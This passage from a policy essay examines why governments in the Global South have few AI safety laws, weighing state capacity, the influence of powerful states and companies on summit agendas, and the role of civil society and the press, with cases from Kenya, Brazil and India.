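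India has continued to promote AI while reconsidering regulation. Nadkarni reports that the government has approved 9.3 million hours of processor time for 237 projects, equivalent to about 1,060 processors running continuously for a year. It is also funding 13 projects on responsible AI, in areas such as bias, deepfake detection and risk assessment. A government can build up an AI industry and still support work on safety, and some of the same money can pay for both.

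### What the evidence on capacity shows

Emerging economies produced more than half of the new national AI strategies in Stanford HAI's count for 2024. A few officials can write a strategy without inspectors, courts or a budget for enforcement, which helps explain why strategies have spread faster than laws. The new strategies also suggest that these governments are paying attention to AI, though not always to its risks.

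Governments in the Global South are also less likely to implement what they adopt. GIRAI puts the implementation rate at 45% in the Global South and 55% worldwide. Because the Global South and Global North contribute roughly equal numbers of cases, this implies a rate of about 65% in the Global North.

Even so, most of the gap comes from having fewer frameworks, and only a small part from weak implementation. The average country in the Global South has frameworks on 4.7 topics and shows signs of acting on about two of them. If it implemented them at the Global North's estimated rate, it would act on about three, still fewer than the Global North's average of about seven. Limited capacity may explain why these countries have fewer frameworks, since drafting also takes staff, but so may a lack of interest.

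The figures are also only a rough guide to whether a state can enforce rules. A government can implement a strategy by running a training course, which shows very little about whether it can investigate a bank. And GIRAI's local experts will find more evidence in countries where ministries publish what they do.

Computing power is distributed even more unevenly. Stanford HAI counted 44 state-backed AI computing clusters in Europe and Central Asia (about one per 20 million people), 8 in Latin America (about one per 80 million) and 2 in South Asia (about one per billion). The count doesn't reflect size, so one large cluster could be more useful than several small ones.

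This shortage helps explain why ministers talk so much about infrastructure. It is a weaker reason for the lack of rules on everyday harm, because a regulator can check a lender for discrimination with loan records, a statistician and an ordinary laptop. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, by contrast, can take a great deal of computing power.

### Silence about risk and missing statutes

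Kenyan officials discussed AI risk a good deal in 2026. Raymond Omollo, the senior civil servant for internal security, warned of cyberattacks on government institutions and of AI-driven manipulation before the election (Ngugi, 2026, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*). In July the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to lead the national strategy and coordinate policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). A separate technical committee proposed a national defence against AI-enabled cyber threats and deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). News of the proposal came on the same day in December as the news that the Senate should drop the bill.

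India's central bank dealt with a danger from frontier AI before the government had drafted any AI law. In early June the Reserve Bank gave banks and other firms it supervises until the end of the month to assess gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier models, and required their boards to approve the assessments. Later that month it published draft guidance on how banks and other lenders should manage the risks of AI models, including models from outside suppliers.

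These examples suggest that limited capacity, where it matters, explains missing statutes better than it explains silence about risk. But the link between capacity and statutes is imperfect. Canada and Britain have well-staffed regulators but no general AI law, while Peru, which is much poorer, has one. Governments at every level of income can also put growth first. Chile's government wants looser rules, although Chile is one of the richer countries in Latin America.

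A defender of the capacity view could reply that a missing statute matters less in Britain, where existing regulators can investigate a bank. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from how many laws a country has to how well its officials can use them. A poor country that relied on existing regulators, as Britain does, would need them to be capable of such investigations.

### Cheaper ways to act

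Kenya already has a data protection commissioner, a communications regulator and a central bank that licenses digital lenders. The central bank could require lenders to test whether their software unfairly rejects some groups, and to give borrowers reasons for decisions. That would probably cost less than creating a new institution, because the central bank's staff already supervise these lenders. Ngugi argues that many of the harms the bill covers fall within existing regulators' powers, or would with modest changes. Risper Onyango, a data protection expert quoted in The Standard, would also let each sector work out rules for its own uses of AI.

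One clause in Nyamu's bill could be the start of a compromise. It would let the AI commissioner delegate powers to any regulator that Parliament has established, according to Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary on the bill. A small office could therefore write common standards and leave inspections to officials who already visit banks and hospitals. Oraro warns that companies could receive conflicting orders unless the bill clearly separates the commissioner's role from those of the data protection and cybercrime authorities.

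Sector regulators leave gaps, however. Ordinary employers don't need a licence to hire people, so jobseekers have no equivalent of the central bank to turn to. Data protection law often doesn't fill this gap because, as in Nigeria, it protects people much less once a person approves the software's decision. Covering hiring software properly would probably require a short amendment to employment or data protection law, which is still much less work than a general AI statute.

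Regional bodies could share some of the technical work. Employers in Nairobi, Kampala and Dar es Salaam may buy the same recruitment program, and one team of specialists could test it for all three countries. The African Union already encourages such cooperation in its strategy. Shared testing would make better use of scarce experts, but an official in each country would still need the legal power to demand changes when the program failed.

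## The view that powerful states and companies set the agenda

Some critics of the international process think much of the reason some governments say little about AI safety is that they have little influence over what other governments mean by it. Training more inspectors would not give Kenya or Nepal much of that influence. These critics say a few rich countries wrote the founding texts, chose severe risks from frontier models as the main subject and built the institutes that test those models. Governments that arrived later could sign or stay away. Trade also constrains governments, because a country that exports to the United States may hesitate to pass rules that American technology companies dislike.

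Suppose Maravia's justice minister attends her first AI summit hoping for help with voice-cloning fraud against pensioners. The sessions are about biological weapons and models that escape human control. Ten governments have been negotiating the declaration for months, and she can only suggest a few changes of wording on the last afternoon. She signs it and goes home without the help she came for. Anyone who counted speeches on AI safety that year would conclude that Maravia was uninterested.

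### Who joined the early initiatives

In May 2019 the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a set of principles. As Stanford HAI notes, only OECD members and a few partners could take part. The partners included Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru, but no country in Africa or South Asia. A month later the G20 adopted principles based on the OECD's text, so India, South Africa, Indonesia and China endorsed a standard that other governments had largely written.

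*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, measured participation in seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. Every country in the group that contains Western Europe, the United States and Canada was party to at least one.

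The seven members of the G7 were the only countries party to every initiative. No other country could have been, since only G7 members could join a G7 statement. Stanford HAI similarly found that only Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed every major initiative from 2019 to 2025. The other two G7 members, the United States and the United Kingdom, refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, so the fall from seven to five reflects two powerful countries' decision to opt out rather than any country's exclusion.

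The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, but it depends on which initiatives the advisory body counted. The body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. Had it included them, almost every country would have been party to at least one initiative. The pattern reverses for UNESCO's readiness assessments, which examine a country's laws, institutions and infrastructure for AI. Stanford HAI finds that participants are concentrated in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South and South-East Asia, while the United States, China and much of Western Europe have not taken part. But UNESCO designed the assessments to help countries build capacity, so a government that takes part gets advice about its own rules and no influence over other countries' rules.

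### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 brought more countries into the discussion of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, including China, India, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Britain chose the subject, mainly the severe risks of the most capable models. The hosts of the Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement there, but China did not.

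The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger, with more than 100 countries and many civil society groups. Its organisers prioritised the needs of the Global South and the environment. India and the African Union helped shape the outcome, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Sixty-four participants signed the final statement, including the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain said the text gave too little attention to national security, and the Trump administration wanted to put innovation first.

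New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). When it closed, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Secure and trustworthy AI was one of seven themes, and most of the others concerned skills, access, science and economic growth. The text contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

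The word "safety" was in the title of the first summit and none of the later ones. This change of subject partly supports the critics. When more governments gained influence over the agenda, they moved it towards access and growth, which suggests that severe risk had been the earlier hosts' priority. But the change also counts against the idea that these governments had safety proposals they had been unable to get onto the agenda.

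### The two UN bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. The panel reviews evidence, and the Dialogue is a forum where governments, companies and civil society discuss how to respond. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the Dialogue as a direct response to unequal power over AI. It sees the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair the Dialogue as a move away from the usual Western group.

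The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States forced the vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked for fair inclusion in shaping AI governance.

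The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 national delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. Participants repeatedly raised unequal access to AI, weak infrastructure, human rights and child protection.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultation before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies and civil society, put safety first. The ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it can't show which cared more about safety, but it suggests that a forum run by governments will spend much of its time on computers and training.

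Neither body can make rules. The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined even to recommend policies in its first report, in case this made the evidence look political. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants still saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

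### Companies at the leaders' table

AI companies have gained access to heads of government faster than most countries have. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt joined as partner countries, and more than 180 other countries had no seat.

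The following month the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting. Its roughly 44 members include presidents and prime ministers from countries such as Nigeria, Rwanda, Namibia and Togo, as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy aim that would also bring the companies more customers.

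Access is only weak evidence of control. The G7 leaders' main AI commitments at Évian concerned children, and included age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated images of child abuse. Companies did not obviously need a summit to get these commitments.

### The network of safety institutes

The specialists who decide how to test a model do much of the practical work of defining safety. Their main international forum began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* notes that Kenya was the only African member. It still is. No country in Latin America or South Asia belongs, although India has its own AI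 Safety Institute.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK government as coordinator. They completed their first guidance on good practice in July 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. It builds mainly on a document by NIST, the American standards agency.

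American officials are open about their influence. NIST (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of the work of its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". If other countries later write the guidance into their laws, they will be adopting methods that ten members agreed on but that are based largely on American work.

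Another, more innocent explanation is that the United States has a great deal of expertise in testing, and a good American method may be the best one available to Kenya or India. Smaller members also write for the network. Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, and France's published advice on what to test first when money and staff are short. The French advice could be useful to a small regulator anywhere, but a regulator in Dhaka can only read the network's guidance after publication and has no say in which abilities or languages the testers cover.

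### Brazil's digital markets bill

A powerful state can discourage another country's rules most directly through trade. Every year the Office of the United States Trade Representative publishes a report on foreign trade barriers. American industry groups submit complaints beforehand, and the government can use the report in negotiations or to justify tariffs. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counts nine jurisdictions whose digital competition rules appear in the report, including Brazil, which is listed for a bill it has not yet passed.

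The bill, PL 4675/2025, is about competition and separate from Brazil's AI bill. It would let CADE, the antitrust authority, impose duties on the largest technology platforms without first proving they broke the law. CADE would first decide whether a company was "systemically relevant", then set its obligations in a second proceeding. It could, for instance, order a company to open its app store to rival developers or stop ranking its own products first. Only groups with revenue above 50 billion reais ($8.7 billion) worldwide or 5 billion reais in Brazil could qualify, and Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all easily meet that threshold.

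Brazil's government sent the bill to Congress in September 2025 and paused it the following summer. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) attributes the pause to American tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying. The bill came back in a narrower form. In mid-November its rapporteur, Aliel Machado, was still negotiating with the Big Center, a bloc of parties that trade their support and decide most votes (Ribeiro, 2026, *House to vote on Big Tech rules*). By 1 December the House had still not voted, and American trade pressure was growing (Mann, 2026, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*).

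The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill two days later and sent it to the Senate. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's Big Tech bill clears the House, minus some teeth* (2026) explains that Machado had rewritten it three times to win votes, each time making the rules slower and harder to trigger. No platform is likely to face a binding obligation before 2028. But deputies rejected amendments that would have weakened the bill further by requiring a prior conviction before CADE could designate a company, or by giving Congress the final decision on designations, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

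US pressure probably helped delay the bill, but the Chamber still passed it. It is harder to judge how much the pressure weakened the text, because Machado also needed the votes of Brazilian parties with their own objections. Brazil also has a large economy, and a government that depends more on American customers might have given up in August.

### Whether trade pressure has reached AI bills

American companies and officials treat some AI rules as trade barriers. The Consumer Technology Association, an American industry group, listed AI measures among the barriers it wanted the Trade Representative to address. Public Citizen includes AI laws among the digital rules at stake in the dispute and gives the EU's AI Act as its example. The 2026 barriers report also has a new section on AI in South Korea. But The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* describes that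 section as a complaint that Korea shut American firms out of government contracts for processors and cloud services, which is an ordinary trade grievance unrelated to Korea's frontier AI rules.

The United States can now pursue such complaints formally through reciprocal trade agreements, which deal with barriers it has identified. *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) lists signed agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala, among others, and an announced framework for one with India. The list does not show whether any of the agreements limits rules on AI.

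Access to American models may also become a source of pressure. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to frontier models. Governments with that worry have a reason to avoid disputes with Washington over AI rules.

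None of this is a documented case of an AI safety bill in Latin America, Africa or South Asia failing because of American pressure. The known reasons for the delays there, such as Brazil's election and Chile's change of government, are mostly domestic. Quiet pressure would be difficult to detect, because a minister who decides against drafting a bill over a tariff threat has no reason to announce it. Trade pressure on AI bills is plausible, and Brazil's competition bill shows how it could work, but there is too little evidence so far to rely on it as an explanation for missing AI laws.

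### Why the wider summits produced weaker texts

Defenders of small forums can cite the summits as evidence. Stanford HAI observes that consensus became harder to reach as participation grew more inclusive. The 28 countries at Bletchley agreed on a particular danger, whereas New Delhi's text drew three times as many countries but required very little of them. Of the advisory body's seven initiatives, only the Council of Europe's has produced a binding treaty. Its drafters included several Latin American governments but none from Africa or South Asia.

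But more than the number of countries changed. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and reversed much of American policy on AI. According to *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025. Small forums weakened too. In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies report voluntarily on how they manage risk. The leaders' declarations at the 2026 Évian summit did not mention it.

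Chatham House, a British think tank, blames the deadlock on the two leading AI powers. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods. If this is right, the two countries would fail to reach an enforceable agreement even if they met alone, so excluding Kenya and Bangladesh from the summits would not help.

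### Empty seats and choices at home

Governments with few AI specialists can struggle to take part even when they are invited. At least 30 UN members had no delegation at the Geneva Dialogue, and 72 cast no vote on the scientific panel. Some of those absences will have had other causes, but a country with two AI specialists would have had to choose among the meetings held that July. From 6 to 10 July, the Dialogue overlapped in Geneva with the ITU's AI summit and a UN forum on the information society. China's World AI Conference opened in Shanghai a week later.

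At an ITU meeting on AI governance in 2025, 76% of more than 9,000 attendees came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). That figure is weak evidence of who could negotiate a text. Paying for a few permanent negotiators, perhaps shared between neighbouring countries, might help a small state more than another invitation would.

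A less sympathetic reply is that some governments complain of exclusion abroad while avoiding rules at home. Nigeria can regulate recruitment software and Pakistan can set penalties for deepfakes regardless of what happens at summits. India was in the G20 long before 2019, signed the Bletchley Declaration and hosted its own summit, but at the time of that summit it still preferred voluntary guidelines to a general AI law. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, but a Senate committee there has advised against its AI bill. Canada has endorsed every major initiative and has no general AI law either.

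Motives are hard to prove, and a government can sincerely object to exclusion while being reluctant to regulate. Some evidence also links participation in international initiatives to domestic legislation. Brazil, Colombia and Peru endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, and all three have since produced a general AI bill or law. Taking part may have helped them, or governments with more capable officials may be more likely both to join such initiatives and to draft laws. On balance, exclusion explains the content of the international debate much better than it explains which countries have their own laws.

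### The case for including more countries early

In 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan gave five arguments for including other countries early, and later events allow a partial test of them. One is that, as AI abilities spread, governance will eventually need most countries' cooperation. This still looks sound, but it doesn't establish whether those countries need to be included from the start.

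Adan argues for including countries early because those that help write an agreement are more likely to stay committed to it, and cites two failed treaties that rich countries led and others distrusted, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. These examples support the argument less than they seem to, because the decisive opposition came from inside the rich countries. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, an OECD member, withdrew, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting treaty in 2012 after protests in European cities. Distrust of closed negotiations did contribute heavily to both failures. Early inclusion also didn't keep the United States and Britain committed to the AI summits. They had been part of every major initiative before the Paris summit, where they refused to sign the declaration.

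Adan also warned that excluded countries might turn to a rival coalition, probably one led by China. This prediction has held up fairly well. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. But China made the proposal after Paris had opened the summits to more than 100 countries, so wider invitations did not prevent it. Few African governments signed, and participants in the Brookings discussion thought the organisation had so far offered little of substance. Governments outside the main AI powers seem to be avoiding a commitment to any one coalition.

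The argument from expertise has better support. People in the Global South do much of the work of labelling data for AI systems, and their governments face problems that are rare in richer countries. Outsiders' tests can also go wrong because of language. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Evaluators who work only in standard national languages would miss such failures. The network of institutes has no member from South Asia, where people speak hundreds of languages.

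Adan's remaining argument is ethical. AI products affect people everywhere, so their governments should have a say in the rules. Governments can be entitled to that say even if a summit produces only a weak declaration, but the argument depends on them speaking for the people whom AI affects. A minister from Maravia could have a full vote at every summit and use it to ask for data centres, while nobody raised voice cloning on behalf of the pensioners who lost their savings.

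## The view that debate depends on civil society, the press and public concern

Politicians can raise a harm such as voice-cloning fraud at a summit only if they know about it. They usually learn of it because an organised group has documented cases, reporters have covered them and voters have begun to care. Documenting and reporting take money and trained staff, and on this view a few countries have most of both.

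Maravia did fairly well by this standard, since newspapers published the fraudsters' recordings and the police counted the cases. A neighbouring country could have just as much of this fraud but no technology reporters and no pensioners' association. If its police filed each complaint as an ordinary theft, nobody would notice that cloned voices connected the cases, no member of parliament would ask about them, and there would be no debate.

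Mexico's law on intimate images fits this explanation because it began with a campaign by victims. South Korea's tougher deepfake law and OpenAI's admission about the German wiki also fit, because both followed press reports.

### Civil society's access to policymaking

Only 36 of the 135 countries in GIRAI have working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. It also found just 31 instances of governments consulting a range of groups while putting their AI frameworks into practice. At least 60 of the 99 countries without a working mechanism are outside Africa, since the index covers 39 African countries.

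Groups also need to know which systems are in use before they can object to them, and only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a survey report by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, 45% of respondents said that secrecy about when and how organisations use AI made it harder to hold them to account. Argentina's government created a unit for AI in security in 2024. A consultant interviewed by CIVICUS said that several organisations filed freedom of information requests about the unit's work and got no answer.

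Only 17% of the groups in the survey try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. A Nigerian respondent said the country lacked experts who could audit companies' systems for bias, so groups there could not credibly challenge the companies. Other respondents feared that a government might retaliate or cancel their registration if they criticised its surveillance.

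These obstacles may explain why African civil society groups, according to GIRAI, mostly raise awareness, train people and build partnerships, and do less to hold anyone accountable. A workshop costs less than an audit and is less likely to anger a ministry. Global Center on AI Governance's *The outsized role of African civil society and universities* instead emphasises how much these groups achieve despite their difficulties. Both descriptions can be true, because where a government does little about AI, a few small organisations may do much of the work.

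CIVICUS also rates how freely people can organise and speak in each country. In 2025 only 7.2% of the world's population lived in countries with one of its two best ratings, about half the share of the year before. A change that large in one year must come mostly from new ratings for populous countries. But a poor rating doesn't rule out an effective campaign. Brazil has been rated "obstructed", the third category, since 2018.

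### The campaign around Brazil's AI bill

Before PL 2338/2023, Brazil's Congress was considering Bill 21/20, which would have left companies largely to regulate themselves. According to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, academics and NGOs warned that it would weaken protections Brazilians already had. CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society’s Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* credits civil society pressure with the Senate's decision to hold public hearings and consultations on a replacement.

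Much of that pressure came from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 academic and civil society organisations. It sent proposals to the Senate's commission of jurists in July 2022 and published a letter supporting PL 2338/2023 the following June. It also ran petitions, wrote legal analyses and met members of Congress.

The coalition then had to defend the new bill. In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a text that left out chapters on rights, according to *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*. The version the Senate passed a year later still gave people a right to an explanation and a right to contest decisions that significantly affect them.

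The coalition lost on other points. Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* describes an open letter in which the coalition asked for a ban on police use of facial recognition. CIVICUS reports that facial recognition cameras remain widespread, with little oversight. Under pressure from technology companies, senators left content recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list. They also removed most references to "information integrity" after companies and opposition politicians equated them with censorship. Brazilian industry groups and data centre executives also lobbied for a weaker bill.

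Since the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies, the coalition has struggled to see the changes under discussion. In August 2025 it sent the Chamber's AI committee two briefings on the bill's rights and risk levels, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), and asked for a meeting. By December it was asking the rapporteur to publish his text and allow time to study it, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025).

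Distance adds to the cost. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, told CIVICUS that government agencies are mostly in Brasília, while civil society groups are in Rio, São Paulo and the north-east. Companies can afford to keep people in the capital permanently, so they get to know the lawmakers and regulators.

CIVICUS may overstate what the campaign achieved, since it represents civil society groups itself. Senators also had the EU's AI Act as a model and might have abandoned Bill 21/20 anyway. Still, the coalition probably helped decide which bill Congress considered and helped keep individual rights in it, though it has not been able to make the Chamber vote.

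Brazilian groups have also won cases under older laws, without needing an AI bill. The consumer organisation IDEC used a consumer protection law to sue ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their consent. CHRGJ reports a fine of 500,000 reais, or roughly $90,000.

### An African hub for AI safety

Some African groups work on AI safety under that name. One is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town runs with the Global Center on AI Governance. The center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes the hub's work as research, policy development and training on both the reliability of AI systems and their protection from attack.

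One of its main projects concerns harm to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build registers of AI-related abuse. This resembles the step that the explanation says must come first. If twenty women in different towns have each received threats with fabricated images, a legislator can see from a register that the cases form a pattern.

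The center also published a paper proposing an African agenda for AI safety. The paper covers disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime, lost jobs and environmental damage, and ends with a five-part action plan. Most of this is AI safety in the broad sense.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the center and 14 other organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, with members from Africa, India and Latin America. It plans community-led assessments of AI and shared research on harms. These initiatives are too new to have much of a record, and training researchers may take years to affect legislation.

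Civil society groups have found it easier to get into international meetings than to influence the results. In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, Sengupta (2026) describes a project that National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative set up to give academics and civil society more influence at the New Delhi summit. After the summit, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* argued that civil society needed a seat where officials negotiate the texts, not just on panels. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* acknowledges that New Delhi created more openings for civil society but compares the summits to trade shows. Many groups can't afford the travel or get visas.

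### Who pays for the work

Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office are the main funders of both the African Hub and GIRAI. GIRAI also received some money from a Latin American development bank. The center's other funders include the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Germany's development agency and South Africa's science department, which is the only African funder on its list.

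There is little sign that this money bought Canada a good score on GIRAI, where it ranks below Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The greater risk is that the work will stop if a foreign government changes its priorities. IDRC lists USAID, the American aid agency, among the funders of GIRAI's first edition. The US government closed USAID in 2025, and the agency does not appear among the funders of the second edition.

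Technology companies also pay for some of the center's work. Meta commissioned a report on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Google commissioned model rules for testing AI and a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. The toolkit may still be sound, and without Google's money the authorities' officials might have had no training at all. But an authority that wants to be independent would do well to have someone else check the toolkit.

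Funders also affect which questions groups can ask. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India there is plenty of money for people who want to build a safety institute, design guardrails or work with the government on regulation. In Verma's experience, funding disappears when researchers suggest that "we do not need AI in policing" or welfare. This is one person's account, but it suggests that some kinds of safety work may be well funded in poorer countries while opposition to a particular use of AI gets nothing.

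Figures on grants for AI advocacy by region are hard to find, so the claim that the money is concentrated in a few countries rests mostly on what groups report and on lists of funders. The Gates Foundation gave over $7.5 million to 50 projects using generative AI in low- and middle-income countries, an average of about $150,000 each. The foundation also involved experts to advise on ethics and safety, but the grants supported the use of AI, so they are little evidence of what a watchdog group in Lagos or Dhaka can raise.

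### What newspapers report

Evidence about the press is also thin. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, note that most studies of AI coverage deal with the Global North. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) similarly criticizes the dominance of English-speaking countries. International comparisons often use English-language outlets or a few large newspapers, which many people in Africa and South Asia don't read.

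Bárbara Mota compared 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 by six newspapers in the Global North and six in the Global South. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), the two groups gave very different accounts of AI. Developing countries had the greatest hopes for the technology, especially as a way to depend less on others and develop faster. Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

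Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether North American newspapers are especially worried about AI or just more negative in general. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They added 4,000 articles that appeared in the same searches but weren't mainly about AI. They used two language models to identify the moral of each story and assess its tone.

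Words such as "risk", "greed" and "bias" were more common in the morals of North American stories, and "progress" and "cooperation" were less common. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, compared with 15–25% elsewhere, so North American journalists were less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the regional gap in cautionary stories shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

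Coverage in American papers therefore seems only slightly more negative about AI in particular. Its generally negative tone could still affect policy, because a member of Congress who reads about a faulty hiring program may respond to the story without considering whether the paper is just as negative about other subjects, such as banks. But the study can't show that coverage changed any law, and its regional averages may hide large differences between papers.

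South African and Indian outlets also report harm from AI. Allaham and colleagues examined 12,385 articles describing negative effects of AI, from outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They sorted the effects by type with the help of a language model. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned three kinds of risk.

| Risk mentioned | South Africa | India | United States |
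|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 44.6% | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 32.5% | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2% | 15.5% | 20.2% |

South African outlets wrote about inequality and jobs more often than American ones did, and Indian outlets wrote slightly more often about misuse. Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%) had the highest shares in the category closest to the narrow sense of AI safety, which covers system failures and dangerous abilities. These percentages show which harms journalists chose to cover, not how much they wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the articles were American, and the researchers could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls.

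The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* compares AI coverage from 2020 to 2023 in Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*, *The New York Times* and the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant*. It reports that the coverage was more critical than earlier accounts of journalists hyping AI had suggested. This finding counts against the idea that critical reporting on AI exists only in rich countries, although one large newspaper cannot represent Latin America.

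### Wire stories and company announcements

Many African newsrooms rely on material from elsewhere. In *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025) studied 724 online articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023, all with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline. The French news agency AFP supplied 15% and Reuters 6%. Another 13% came from Research Snipers, a technology news provider, 9% were press releases, and researchers wrote only 4%.

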